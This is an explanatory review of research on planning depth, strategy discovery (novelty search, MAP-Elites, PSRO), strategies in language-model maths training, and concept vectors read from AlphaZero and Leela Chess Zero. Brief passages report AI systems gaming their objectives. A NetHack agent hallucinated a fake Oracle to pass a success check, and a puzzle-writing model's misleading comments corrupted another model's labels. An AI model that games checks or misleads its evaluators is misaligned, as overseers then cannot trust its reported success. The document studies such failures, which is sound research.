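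A single move doesn't show how far ahead a player looked. A player who creates two threats at once, so that the opponent can block only one, may have worked through the opponent's replies or may have recognised the shape from earlier games. The researchers therefore fitted a model to each player's choices over many moves. The model scores a position by the patterns on the board, such as three tokens in a row, and searches ahead from the moves that look most promising. Planning depth is how far ahead the fitted model searches.

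The estimate of planning depth therefore depends on the model. If the model lacked a pattern that experts recognise, the researchers might wrongly attribute the experts' good moves to deeper search. To guard against this, they also tested the model against response times and eye movements, as van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) describe in an earlier version of the paper.

Estimated depth increased with skill, both in the laboratory and in a much larger set of games played on phones. Experts were also better at reconstructing positions from memory, so their knowledge of patterns had probably improved too. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the study, places it in the long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from searching ahead. The study supports a role for search, but it doesn't show that search matters more than pattern recognition.

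Planning depth is easier to interpret than strategic tension because it describes something a player does to choose a move. It is also easier to test in the model. Researchers could increase the search depth, change nothing else, and have the old and new versions play each other. If the new version won more often, they could conclude that deeper search is enough to improve the program. Testing whether the same is true of people would need a separate experiment.

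### Teaching the pattern to some players

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals between 2014 and 2020. On average, a professional's move gave a chance of winning 3.52 percentage points lower than the move the program Leela Zero would have chosen. Professionals who could use AI programs began to close this gap after Leela Zero became public in October 2017. South Korea's military service created something close to an experiment, since it left some professionals without access for at least six months, and they showed no clear improvement.

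This comparison is better evidence of a cause than a trend over time would be, because both groups lived through the same years and could have heard about the same fashionable moves. But the soldiers also played in at most one tournament a month and had little time to study, so they might have fallen behind even without AI. The study also used Leela Zero to evaluate play, so a player who copied the program's preferred moves would appear to improve even where its evaluations were wrong. Players with access received everything the program offered, including its moves, its estimates of the chance of winning and its expected continuations, so the comparison can't show which of these helped, or whether novelty or tension contributed.

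A stronger test would teach one pattern to some learners and not to others:

1. Measure everyone's performance, then assign them to two groups at random.
2. Teach the pattern to one group. Give the other equally long and equally interesting lessons on something else.
3. Check in new games that the first group has adopted the pattern and the second has not.
4. Compare performance against opponents who don't know which group a player belongs to, and again some months later.

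If players who were taught the pattern adopted it but performed no better than untaught players, the pattern would probably be only a correlate of skill. If they improved without adopting it, something else in the lessons must have helped. Researchers taught ideas from AlphaZero to four grandmasters without an untaught group for comparison, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the lessons from that of ordinary practice.

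Learners can't follow the instruction "raise the largest eigenvalue", and beginners' tension is already too high. A teacher would have to turn the finding into usable advice, such as leaving a local fight once the group is safe enough and playing where one move affects two other areas. If that advice failed, the advice might be at fault rather than the pattern.

This difficulty does not arise with programs. Researchers could have one copy of KataGo choose the move with the highest tension among those it rates as almost equally good, and have another copy choose among such moves at random. If the first copy won more games against human professionals, higher tension would be a cause of success against people, at least for a player as strong as KataGo.

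Either experiment would need many games. A gain of 20 Elo points raises a player's expected score against an equal opponent only from 0.50 to 0.53, and detecting it reliably from wins and losses would take about 2,400 games. Scoring every move with an engine would take fewer games, but the scores could be biased towards players who have learned to play like the engine. A new game such as four in a row would be more practical to start with, because researchers can teach it to beginners. The lessons might not help experts, though, because a pattern that separates beginners from good players may not separate good players from the best. Similarly, the network that identified chess amateurs well did much worse with top players.

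## How can you search for strategies that nobody has described?

Records of play contain only what people already do. If strong players all avoid a strategy, a study of their games will miss it, and a comparison with weaker players may even make it look like a mistake. Until 2017, for example, good poker players rarely bet much more than the money already in the pot. Mostly bad players made these larger bets, known as overbets, so overbets would have looked like a sign of low skill.

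Libratus, a poker program, beat leading professionals in 2017 while sometimes betting around $10,000 into a pot of $100. Noam Brown, who led the team that built it, describes the match in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. Brown's team gave the professionals a log of all the program's hands each evening, so the players should have been able to exploit these overbets if betting that way was a careless habit, but they still lost. Afterwards they said they would overbet more, and overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games. This is good evidence that overbetting is a real strategy, but it doesn't show how much overbets contributed to the win. Limiting a copy of Libratus to ordinary bets would test that.

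A program can find a strategy that nobody has described because it tries actions that people have learned to avoid. But a program trained only to win often settles on one way of winning. To find many strategies, researchers need a search that also looks for strategies that differ from one another.

### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores winning altogether. It needs one or more behaviour measures, which are numbers that describe how a policy plays, much like the behavioural embedding maps used to compare policies. It then works like this:

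1. Create a set of random policies and let each one play.
2. Use the behaviour measures to turn each policy x into a point b(x).
3. Calculate the policy's novelty, which is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours n₁, …, nₖ among the current policies and an archive of earlier ones:

   novelty(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖b(x) − b(nᵢ)‖.

4. Add the most novel policies to the archive.
5. Copy the most novel policies with small random changes, and repeat from step 2.

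Ignoring the score can help because the strategies that lead to a good one may themselves score badly. A robot that falls over in a new way may be closer to walking than one that stands still.

MAP-Elites uses the score as well, and keeps the best policy it has found of each kind:

1. Divide the range of each behaviour measure into intervals, which together form a grid.
2. Create some random policies and put each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
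3. Pick a policy from the grid at random, copy it with small changes, and let the copy play.
4. Find the copy's cell. If the cell is empty, keep the copy. Otherwise keep whichever of the two policies scores higher.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.

Suppose the game is the simple one in which players gather, build and attack. The first behaviour measure is the share of a policy's actions that are attacks. The second is the share of its actions that come before its first attack. Dividing both measures at 1/3 and 2/3 gives a three-by-three grid. Six policies arrive in this order:

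| Policy | Attacks | Before first attack | Games won | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 60% | Kept: the cell is empty |
| B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 52% | Discarded: A is better |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 35% | Kept: the cell is empty |
| D | 0.15 | 0.75 | 48% | Replaces C |
| E | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20% | Kept: the cell is empty |
| F | 0.40 | 0.50 | 58% | Kept: the cell is empty |

The grid now holds four policies:

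| First attack | Few attacks | Some attacks | Many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | empty | A (60%) | E (20%) |
| Middle | empty | F (58%) | impossible |
| Late | D (48%) | impossible | impossible |

A search for the highest win rate would have kept only A. MAP-Elites discards B, the third-best policy, and keeps E, the worst, because E is the only policy of its kind. Novelty search would also rank E above B. If the archive holds A and C, and k is 1, E's novelty is about 0.30 and B's is about 0.11.

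Three cells must stay empty, since a policy that spends two-thirds of its actions waiting can't spend more than a third of them attacking. But researchers can be wrong about what is impossible. Dharna and colleagues describe a search for ways a simulated humanoid could walk. The researchers measured behaviour by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that this could never be 0. Once they removed a rule that saved time by ending each trial when the body dropped too low, the humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground.

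### Adding opponents one at a time

In a competitive game, a new strategy may be worth finding because it beats the existing ones. Policy Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, searches for such strategies:

1. Start with one or more policies.
2. Play them all against one another and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to find a mix of these policies that is hard to exploit, usually an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by switching to another policy in the table.
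4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from this mix. This is called a best response.
5. Add the new policy to the table and repeat from step 2 until a new policy can no longer gain anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, a search that starts with "always rock" adds "always paper". The best mix of these two is all paper, so the search next adds "always scissors", which beats paper. With all three strategies available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Nothing beats this mix, so the search stops.

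PSRO needs no behaviour measures, but it searches only for policies that do better against the current mix. If two quite different plans beat the same opponents equally well, training will probably find one of them, and nothing then directs the search towards the other. In a large game, training also finds only an approximate best response, so the search may stop even though a winning strategy exists.

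Each new policy in PSRO usually learns from scratch, even though it needs many of the same basic skills as the others. Neural population learning avoids this repeated learning by holding all the policies in one network. The network receives the situation s and a list of numbers σ that describes the mix of opponents to beat, so its policy is π(a | s, σ). In rock-paper-scissors, σ = (1, 0, 0) might stand for an opponent who always plays rock, and the trained network would respond with paper.

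The policies share the network's weights and train together, so a skill learned against one opponent can be used against the others. Earlier policies can also keep improving after later ones join. The shared weights may make the policies more alike than separately trained ones would be, so researchers should check that changing σ changes how the network plays.

### Who decides what counts as new?

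The behaviour measures that researchers choose before a search determine which strategies can count as new. In the worked example, one policy might raid the enemy's workers while another attacks the enemy's army. If both attack equally often and start equally early, they belong in the same cell, and MAP-Elites discards one.

Measures that are too sensitive cause the opposite problem. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play Pokémon Red and received a reward whenever the screen looked different enough from earlier screens. Its developer wanted the reward to make the program explore, but it stayed in the first town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Requiring a larger difference between screens solved the problem.

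Researchers can have a network learn the behaviour measures instead of choosing them by hand. They might train an autoencoder on the first policies' play traces, use its compressed version of each trace as the measures, and retrain it as new kinds of play appear. The search can then distinguish policies by differences that no designer thought of.

The objection is that the search depends on which differences the embedding registers. An encoder that only counts bets, for example, would put an honest poker player and a bluffer who bet equally often in the same cell. An encoder that is sensitive to the shuffle would make a lucky deal look like a new strategy. Retraining the encoder may not help, because the search has already discarded one of any two policies that the old encoder put in the same cell.

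A language model can also judge what is new, but it can be misled. ACES, a system that Dharna and colleagues describe, used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required. The goal was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. In one test, the first model began adding comments that listed skills its puzzles didn't require. The second model copied these skills into its labels, so the archive filled up with simple, mislabeled puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

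### Strategy, accident or bug?

A search may find something new that is only an accident or a fault in the game. In the board game Diplomacy, players command the armies and fleets of European powers. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version in which players can't talk to one another. Germany normally relies on armies, but when Diplodocus played Germany, it repeatedly built fleets instead and attacked Scandinavia, which left its western border open to France.

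Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop a related program, explains in *AI Finds A Way* that this worked because most people playing France thought a Germany with fleets was no threat and so did not attack. An accident would be unlikely to recur from game to game, and the plan relied on how opponents behave rather than on a software fault.

Zijlstra also tried a related idea from the program. When under attack, he now pushes towards areas that are easy to defend, such as Scandinavia, instead of protecting his home territory. He says this helped him match the program for much of one tournament. He still won't copy the full German opening, which feels too risky to him. The opening depends on France holding back, so it would stop working if French players learned to attack. PSRO would search for this kind of reply.

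NetHack, a game about exploring a dungeon, shows why a high success rate is not enough. One program had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, and it succeeded in 40 per cent of games, which no earlier program had done. When the researchers looked at how it played, they saw that it stayed on the first level, killed and ate a yellow mold, and began to hallucinate, which makes monsters change their appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success counted this as success.

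The program consistently acted to get its reward, so in a sense this was a strategy, but it was useless for finding the real Oracle. Correcting the check would have made the strategy worthless, whereas an overbet would still put pressure on an opponent after any correction to the software. Dharna and colleagues chose surprising accounts, so their collection can't show how often strange behaviour turns out to be useful.

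### Several ways to solve a mathematics problem

Language models can often solve a mathematics problem in more than one way. Developers commonly train them by having the model attempt each problem many times, checking the answers automatically, and making the successful solutions more likely. Two studies from 2026 look for the strategies in such solutions and track them during training, but they define a strategy very differently.

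Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) define a strategy in *The Model Knows Another Way* as a reusable procedure that the model already has and that an instruction can bring out. They fed solutions back through the model that had written them, recorded its activations, and clustered those activations with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. They then read typical correct solutions and merged clusters that seemed to use the same procedure, which left seven candidate strategies.

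To test a candidate, they gave the model either example solutions or a short instruction, such as to start from what the answer must satisfy and work backwards. They kept the candidate only if both moved new solutions into its clusters. Five passed:

- breaking the problem into steps
- setting up equations
- applying a known formula
- working backwards
- asking how the solution would change if one condition were different

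The instructions had 88 per cent of the examples' effect, while placebo instructions of similar length and form had almost none.

This is a better test than naming clusters afterwards, because it shows that the named procedure can produce the pattern. But the researchers merged the clusters themselves, and nobody else sorted the solutions without seeing the labels. An instruction may also change the wording more than the reasoning. A model told to define variables will write "let x be" more often, and that alone could shift its activations.

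Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group solutions by how training on one affects another. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of solution i, which is the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise the logarithm of that solution's probability fastest. The effect of one solution on another is

K(i, j) = Uᵢ · Uⱼ.

Making solution j more likely also makes solution i more likely if K is positive, and less likely if K is negative. Two solutions count as close neighbours if K between them is positive and both have nearly the same K with every other solution in the sample. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if they have exactly the same close neighbours, so the groups don't overlap.

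To compare these groups with familiar solution methods, Huang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label correct solutions by method. Solutions with the same label had much higher values of K than solutions with different labels. This supports the definition, though a model rather than mathematicians assigned the labels. Solutions that use the same method also tend to share words and symbols, which alone could raise K.

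One of their examples shows how narrow a strategy can be under this approach. The task is to find the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3, …. In both strategies, the model finds the ratio 3/5 and writes the answer as (125/9) × (3/5)⁷. One strategy then cancels powers of 3 and 5, while the other multiplies everything out and simplifies the fraction. Both give 243/625. A teacher would probably call this one method with two ways of doing the arithmetic, and both strategies would fit Cui and colleagues' category of applying a formula.

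### Strategies lost and regained in training

Both studies found that ordinary training can make a model's alternatives harder to reach. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition, every standard training method they tried eventually suffered an abrupt fall in accuracy. They watched for this with a warning index,

MEI = ‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖²,

where vᵢ is a gradient like Uᵢ, but taken with respect to the network's output scores instead of its weights. The index is about 1 when the solutions are unrelated and equals the number of solutions when their gradients are identical. It rose before accuracy fell.

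They also prove, under certain assumptions, that standard training concentrates on a single strategy for each problem. A second theorem gives the minimum number of strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy, and they argue that accuracy collapses when training leaves the model with fewer. But this minimum applies to the total across a whole set of problems. For 500 problems and 80 per cent accuracy, it is at most about 290, while a model with just one strategy left per problem would still have 500. The minimum therefore doesn't explain why losing the other strategies for each problem should reduce accuracy.

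Their training experiment is more convincing. Their method, Mesh Learning, suggests several approaches to each problem during training and applies a penalty when solutions from one approach gain probability faster than the rest. With four approaches, it raised one small model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME to 56.7 per cent, compared with 43.3 per cent for the best standard method. The difference is only about four problems out of 30, but Mesh Learning also did best on the other tests in the main comparison. Suggesting approaches without the penalty brought little or no improvement, so the penalty seems to matter, though it might work by making training steadier rather than by preserving strategies.

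Cui and colleagues separate two reasons why an instruction may lose its effect. The model may have started to use the strategy without being told, or it may have stopped responding to the instruction. Suppose that before training, 10 per cent of solutions fall in a strategy's clusters without the instruction and 50 per cent with it. If the share without the instruction later rises to 30 per cent, the model has absorbed half of the original 40-point gap. If the instruction's effect has meanwhile shrunk by 80 per cent, absorption accounts for 50 of those 80 percentage points, and the other 30 count as lost access. Under standard training, the model absorbed some strategies and lost access to others. However, the network could still contain a strategy that its instruction no longer elicits, and a different instruction might bring it out.

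The researchers then designed a training method that keeps the instructions working and makes more attempts with those most likely to give a mixture of right and wrong answers. The model learns nothing when every attempt has the same result. They tested the method on problems that the original model had failed 16 times in a row. It solved 26 per cent of them, while standard training solved 17 per cent and training with five general-purpose instructions, such as to make a plan first, solved 19 per cent. In 73 per cent of the problems the new method solved, the first correct solution used a strategy other than the one the original model favoured.

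## Can new strategic ideas be read from inside a game-playing network and taught to people?

A network that plays better than any person may contain strategic ideas that nobody has described, and researchers can look for them in its activations as well as in its games. A team that included researchers from Google DeepMind extracted such ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and used examples to teach them to four of the world's best players. The players chose AlphaZero's move in 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lessons and in 47 per cent afterwards. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the players learned those ideas or just got better at guessing AlphaZero's moves.

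### Reading human ideas with a probe

Researchers looked for familiar chess ideas in AlphaZero before they looked for new ones. AlphaZero is a good test case because it learned chess entirely from self-play, so it can't have copied ideas from human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to search its network for familiar ideas.

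The network passes a chess position through 20 blocks of layers and gives two outputs, a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1 for the expected result. Each block produces a list of activations, z. A linear probe, like the linear predictor used on the poker programs' vectors, is a weighted sum of these numbers:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

Suppose the idea is the "bishop pair", which a player has while both of their bishops are still on the board. A simple program labels each position 1 if the player to move has the pair and 0 if not. For yes-or-no ideas like this one, the probe converts the sum into a probability. The researchers choose the weights w and the constant b to bring the probe's output as close as possible to the labels, with a penalty on large weights that keeps most of them at zero. They then test the probe on positions that weren't used to fit it. Fitting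 the probe doesn't change the network. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, called the **concept vector** for the bishop pair.

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games, using up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. The concepts they probed for were parts of Stockfish 8's scoring formula and 116 others that they programmed themselves. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every block of AlphaZero's network and at many stages of its training.

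A probe might succeed only because a concept is easy to work out from the board. To check for this, the researchers also trained probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights. For many concepts, probes on the trained network did much better, so training had made the information easier to read.

Probe accuracy for many concepts stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy usually rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off, but for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move, it kept rising through the whole network. Detecting such a threat requires looking one move ahead, so the network seems to look ahead a little even without a search.

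Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he had seen the other results. He thought AlphaZero had first learned what the pieces were worth and later become better at judging attacks on the king. The researchers' measurements of how closely each concept tracked AlphaZero's evaluation suggested the same order.

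### Readable ideas that play no part in the decision

A successful probe shows only that the network's activations correlate with a concept. For example, a probe for "White has castled" could do well by using activations that track how many moves have been played, since most players castle early.

AlphaZero also seems to make little use of one Stockfish concept that it computes, "imbalance", which scores the combination of pieces that each side has. McGrath and colleagues could read it from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from the last one. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from six Stockfish concepts:

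predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + … + w₆c₆ + b).

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The weight on material (the total value of the pieces) grew early in training, and the weights on king safety and mobility grew later. The weight on imbalance ended at almost zero, so imbalance probably has little direct effect on how AlphaZero evaluates a position. These weights are also correlations, and when two concepts tend to rise and fall together, the formula doesn't reliably show which one matters.

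*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), a study of language models that play Go, gives the same warning about earlier work that used a Go network's activations to predict which technical terms human commentators would mention. Being able to predict a term doesn't show that the network applies the idea when it chooses a move.

Probes can also find only ideas that researchers already know how to define. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without labels, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers,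 but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.

The later layers might contain ideas that people have no words for. They might also have dropped information the network no longer needed, or stored information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Comparing a chosen line with rejected ones

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas without defining them in advance. They wanted ideas that explain a plan lasting several moves, so they used AlphaZero's search as well as its network.

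AlphaZero builds a search tree before choosing a move, rather than simply playing the move its network rates most probable. Each branch of the tree is a possible move, and the branches that grow from it are the possible replies. The network's move probabilities guide which branches to explore, and its value output scores the resulting positions. AlphaZero returns more often to branches that score well. By the end of the search, one line of play stands out as the best, while the others have lower scores or fewer visits.

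Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero's chosen line contains more of some idea than a line it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of the rejected one. The researchers look for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

Here v · z multiplies each number in v by the matching activation and adds the results, T is the length of the line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v.

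Suppose there are only three activations and the lines are two moves long:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (5, 2, 4) | (3, 2, 3) |
| After move 2 | (6, 3, 1) | (4, 2, 2) |

The vector (1, 0, 0) scores the chosen line 5 against 3, then 6 against 4. The vector (0, 4, 2) also puts the chosen line ahead by 2 each time, with scores of 16 against 14 and then 14 against 12. The method selects (1, 0, 0), which separates the lines using a single activation, because its numbers add up to 1 instead of 6. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula as written, so a working version has to require a minimum gap, such as 2 in this example.

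The problem is convex, so a program can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁ tends to set most of the numbers in v to zero. Schut and colleagues wanted this because they define a concept as a "unit of knowledge", with nothing irrelevant in it.

One of the layers the researchers studied has 16,384 activations, so a huge number of unrelated vectors can satisfy the conditions from a single pair of lines. They therefore added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one after its first move, its second move and so on, each adding more conditions. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

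The starting positions came from AlphaZero's own games and were limited to those where AlphaZero and an earlier version of it, rated 75 Elo points lower, chose different moves. An idea that explains the difference is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Two filters

A vector found this way might describe only one position, or an idea that every chess player already knows. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove such vectors.

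The first filter tests whether an idea can be taught to another network:

1. Find more positions in which v scores AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as a rejected one after every move. These positions are the idea's prototypes.
2. Take an earlier version of AlphaZero's network as the student. The researchers used the latest version that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
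3. Train the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. Test the student on the remaining prototypes, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors. For the ideas shown in the paper, brief training on a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the prototypes may be good general chess lessons as well as examples of one idea.

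The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. For each set, they found the main directions in which the activations vary, a₁, a₂, … for AlphaZero and h₁, h₂, … for the grandmasters. They then tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

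The first term is the error left after the best reconstruction from human games, and the second is the error left after the best reconstruction from AlphaZero's games. The researchers kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

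Schut and colleagues also found some evidence that there was something new to find. In one late layer, activations for positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games (728 directions, compared with 730 in human games).

However, this is a narrow meaning of "new". A plan that grandmasters understand but seldom get the chance to play could pass the filter, because it would be rare in their games. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, which may have made them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's directions, although the filter still rejected more than a quarter of them.

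### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One of the puzzles comes from early in a game, with White to play. The grandmaster who saw it chose the natural move, which brings a bishop out to a useful square near the centre. AlphaZero sends the bishop further forward, to a square where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had picked. The position is now the same as if White had moved there at once, except that Black's pawn has advanced one square.

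That pawn is on the side of the board where Black's king shelters. Three moves after the retreat, in the line AlphaZero calculated, White lets Black capture the queen in return for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White gives up nine points and gets six back. White then keeps improving the position of the other pieces, without the immediate gain for which players sometimes sacrifice a queen. White has the better game because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

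In another puzzle from the same group, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to give up a pawn near its own king. Schut and colleagues suggest the shared idea is to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term gains, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. They compared the vector with those of known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, which both matter in a great many chess games.

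The method therefore produces examples of an idea but no description of it. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, avoid this by writing ideas as explicit rules from the start. A blind sorting test like those used to check clusters would be useful for AlphaZero's unnamed ideas. If strong players could study a few puzzles from two groups and then sort new ones correctly, the groups would probably correspond to something people can recognise, even if nobody could name it.

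### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested 13 ideas on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, names them: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player studied a different set of three or four ideas, with about four puzzles per idea in each phase.

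In the first phase, the players chose a move in each puzzle and explained their thinking. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third phase, they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which idea a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

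| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16 (44 per cent) better than 7 out of 15.

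Scores rose on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes would be about 5 per cent. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per idea, with a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because scores can change only by whole puzzles, and this mix of results would give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but it is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

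The players' comments were favourable. They called some of AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a plan as useful but "not natural".

### Did the players learn the ideas?

The players could have improved without learning any particular idea. They had already worked through 12 to 16 unusual puzzles and seen the answers, so by the third phase they knew what kind of test they were taking. In many of these positions, a strong player's natural move was wrong. A player who noticed this could score better by distrusting the first move that came to mind.

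Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming, but reply that top players already routinely look for surprising moves and so are probably harder to prime than weaker players. This is plausible, but a grandmaster in a tournament doesn't know in advance that the natural move is likely to be wrong. Adding puzzles in which the natural move is best would help settle the question, because a player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do badly on them.

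A comparison group would help even more. Other grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles chosen without concept vectors. If both groups improved equally, reading AlphaZero's activations would have added nothing to studying its moves, which is how Go professionals already learn from other programs. The researchers made a similar comparison for the student networks, so the evidence about teaching is stronger for networks than for people.

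The scoring also rewarded players for agreeing with AlphaZero, and Kramnik may have had an advantage because he had co-written the earlier study of its play. AlphaZero's preferences also depend partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and examined a famous opening position in which many experts consider two replies equally good. Two of the trained networks gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the other reply a probability almost as high.

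Those probabilities came from the network without its search. The concept method can also leave out lines that AlphaZero's search rates as nearly equal, so the problem may be smaller in the puzzles. Still, a fairer score would measure how much each player's move reduced the chance of winning, preferably as estimated by a different program.

### Missing the idea or missing a move

Another objection, from the Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, is that strong players often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they overlook something important several moves later. The grandmasters may therefore have missed AlphaZero's moves because they calculate less well than it does.

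The bishop puzzle fits this objection well. Luring a pawn forward to create a weakness is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues themselves say. The hard part is seeing that the advanced pawn makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. A player could fully understand the idea and still not find that line.

But the objection doesn't explain why the players improved, since nobody becomes much better at calculating by studying a dozen or so solutions. The examples may have taught them which lines were worth calculating. A grandmaster who has seen AlphaZero give up its queen and then make a quiet move may calculate a little further the next time a queen sacrifice seems to lose. That would be a strategic improvement, though a more general one than learning 13 separate ideas.

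Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some players extra time but no lessons. If those players improved as much as the players who had lessons, the original difficulty was probably calculation. Researchers could also show players two candidate moves and the important lines that follow from each, then ask which they prefer. Players who still chose the natural move would be misjudging the resulting positions, since they wouldn't need to find the lines themselves.

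Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed to draw statistical conclusions. They chose world-class players, of whom there are very few, because they thought only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. They say that differences in puzzle difficulty and overthinking, among other factors, could have affected the scores. The study does show that these players could get closer to AlphaZero's choices after seeing a few examples. It tested them only on puzzles, so it can't show whether the lessons helped anyone win games.

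### Right answers that a network overrides

AlphaZero's concept vectors distinguish chosen lines from rejected ones, but this alone doesn't show that the program relies on them. A more direct test is to amplify a vector. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the network is working,

z′ = z + αv,

and see whether the moves change as expected. A negative α weakens the idea instead.

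Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used this method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They found that Leela's network often computes the winning move in a chess puzzle and then plays a different one, which shows why such a test matters.

In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found that this network looks ahead. When it solves a puzzle, information about the player's second move helps determine the first. Sandmann and colleagues later tested what the network would play if it stopped early, by feeding the activations after each of its 15 layers directly into the part that outputs moves. The resulting policies became stronger with depth, from a rating of 351 at the input to 2268 for the full network.

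In many puzzles, which the researchers call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer gave the right move and the full network did not. They collected 8,648 of these, choosing ones whose solutions were hard to find without looking ahead. The full network solved 23,601 puzzles chosen by the same criteria. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and ended in checkmate in 46 per cent. In about two-thirds of the forgotten puzzles, the full network played a quiet move instead.

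The network had looked ahead even in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the player's second move from the activations with up to 79 per cent accuracy in these puzzles, compared with 90 per cent in the solved ones. This information also affected the output. In one puzzle, cutting a single connection that carried it reduced the probability of the right first move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The look-ahead made the right move more likely, but something else in the network outweighed it.

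Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network was generally biased towards safe play. For each layer, they calculated how much its favoured moves would improve Stockfish's scores for concepts such as the safety of the player's own king. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured safe ones. They then found the direction in the activations that made the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and shifted the activations in the opposite direction near the end of the network. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

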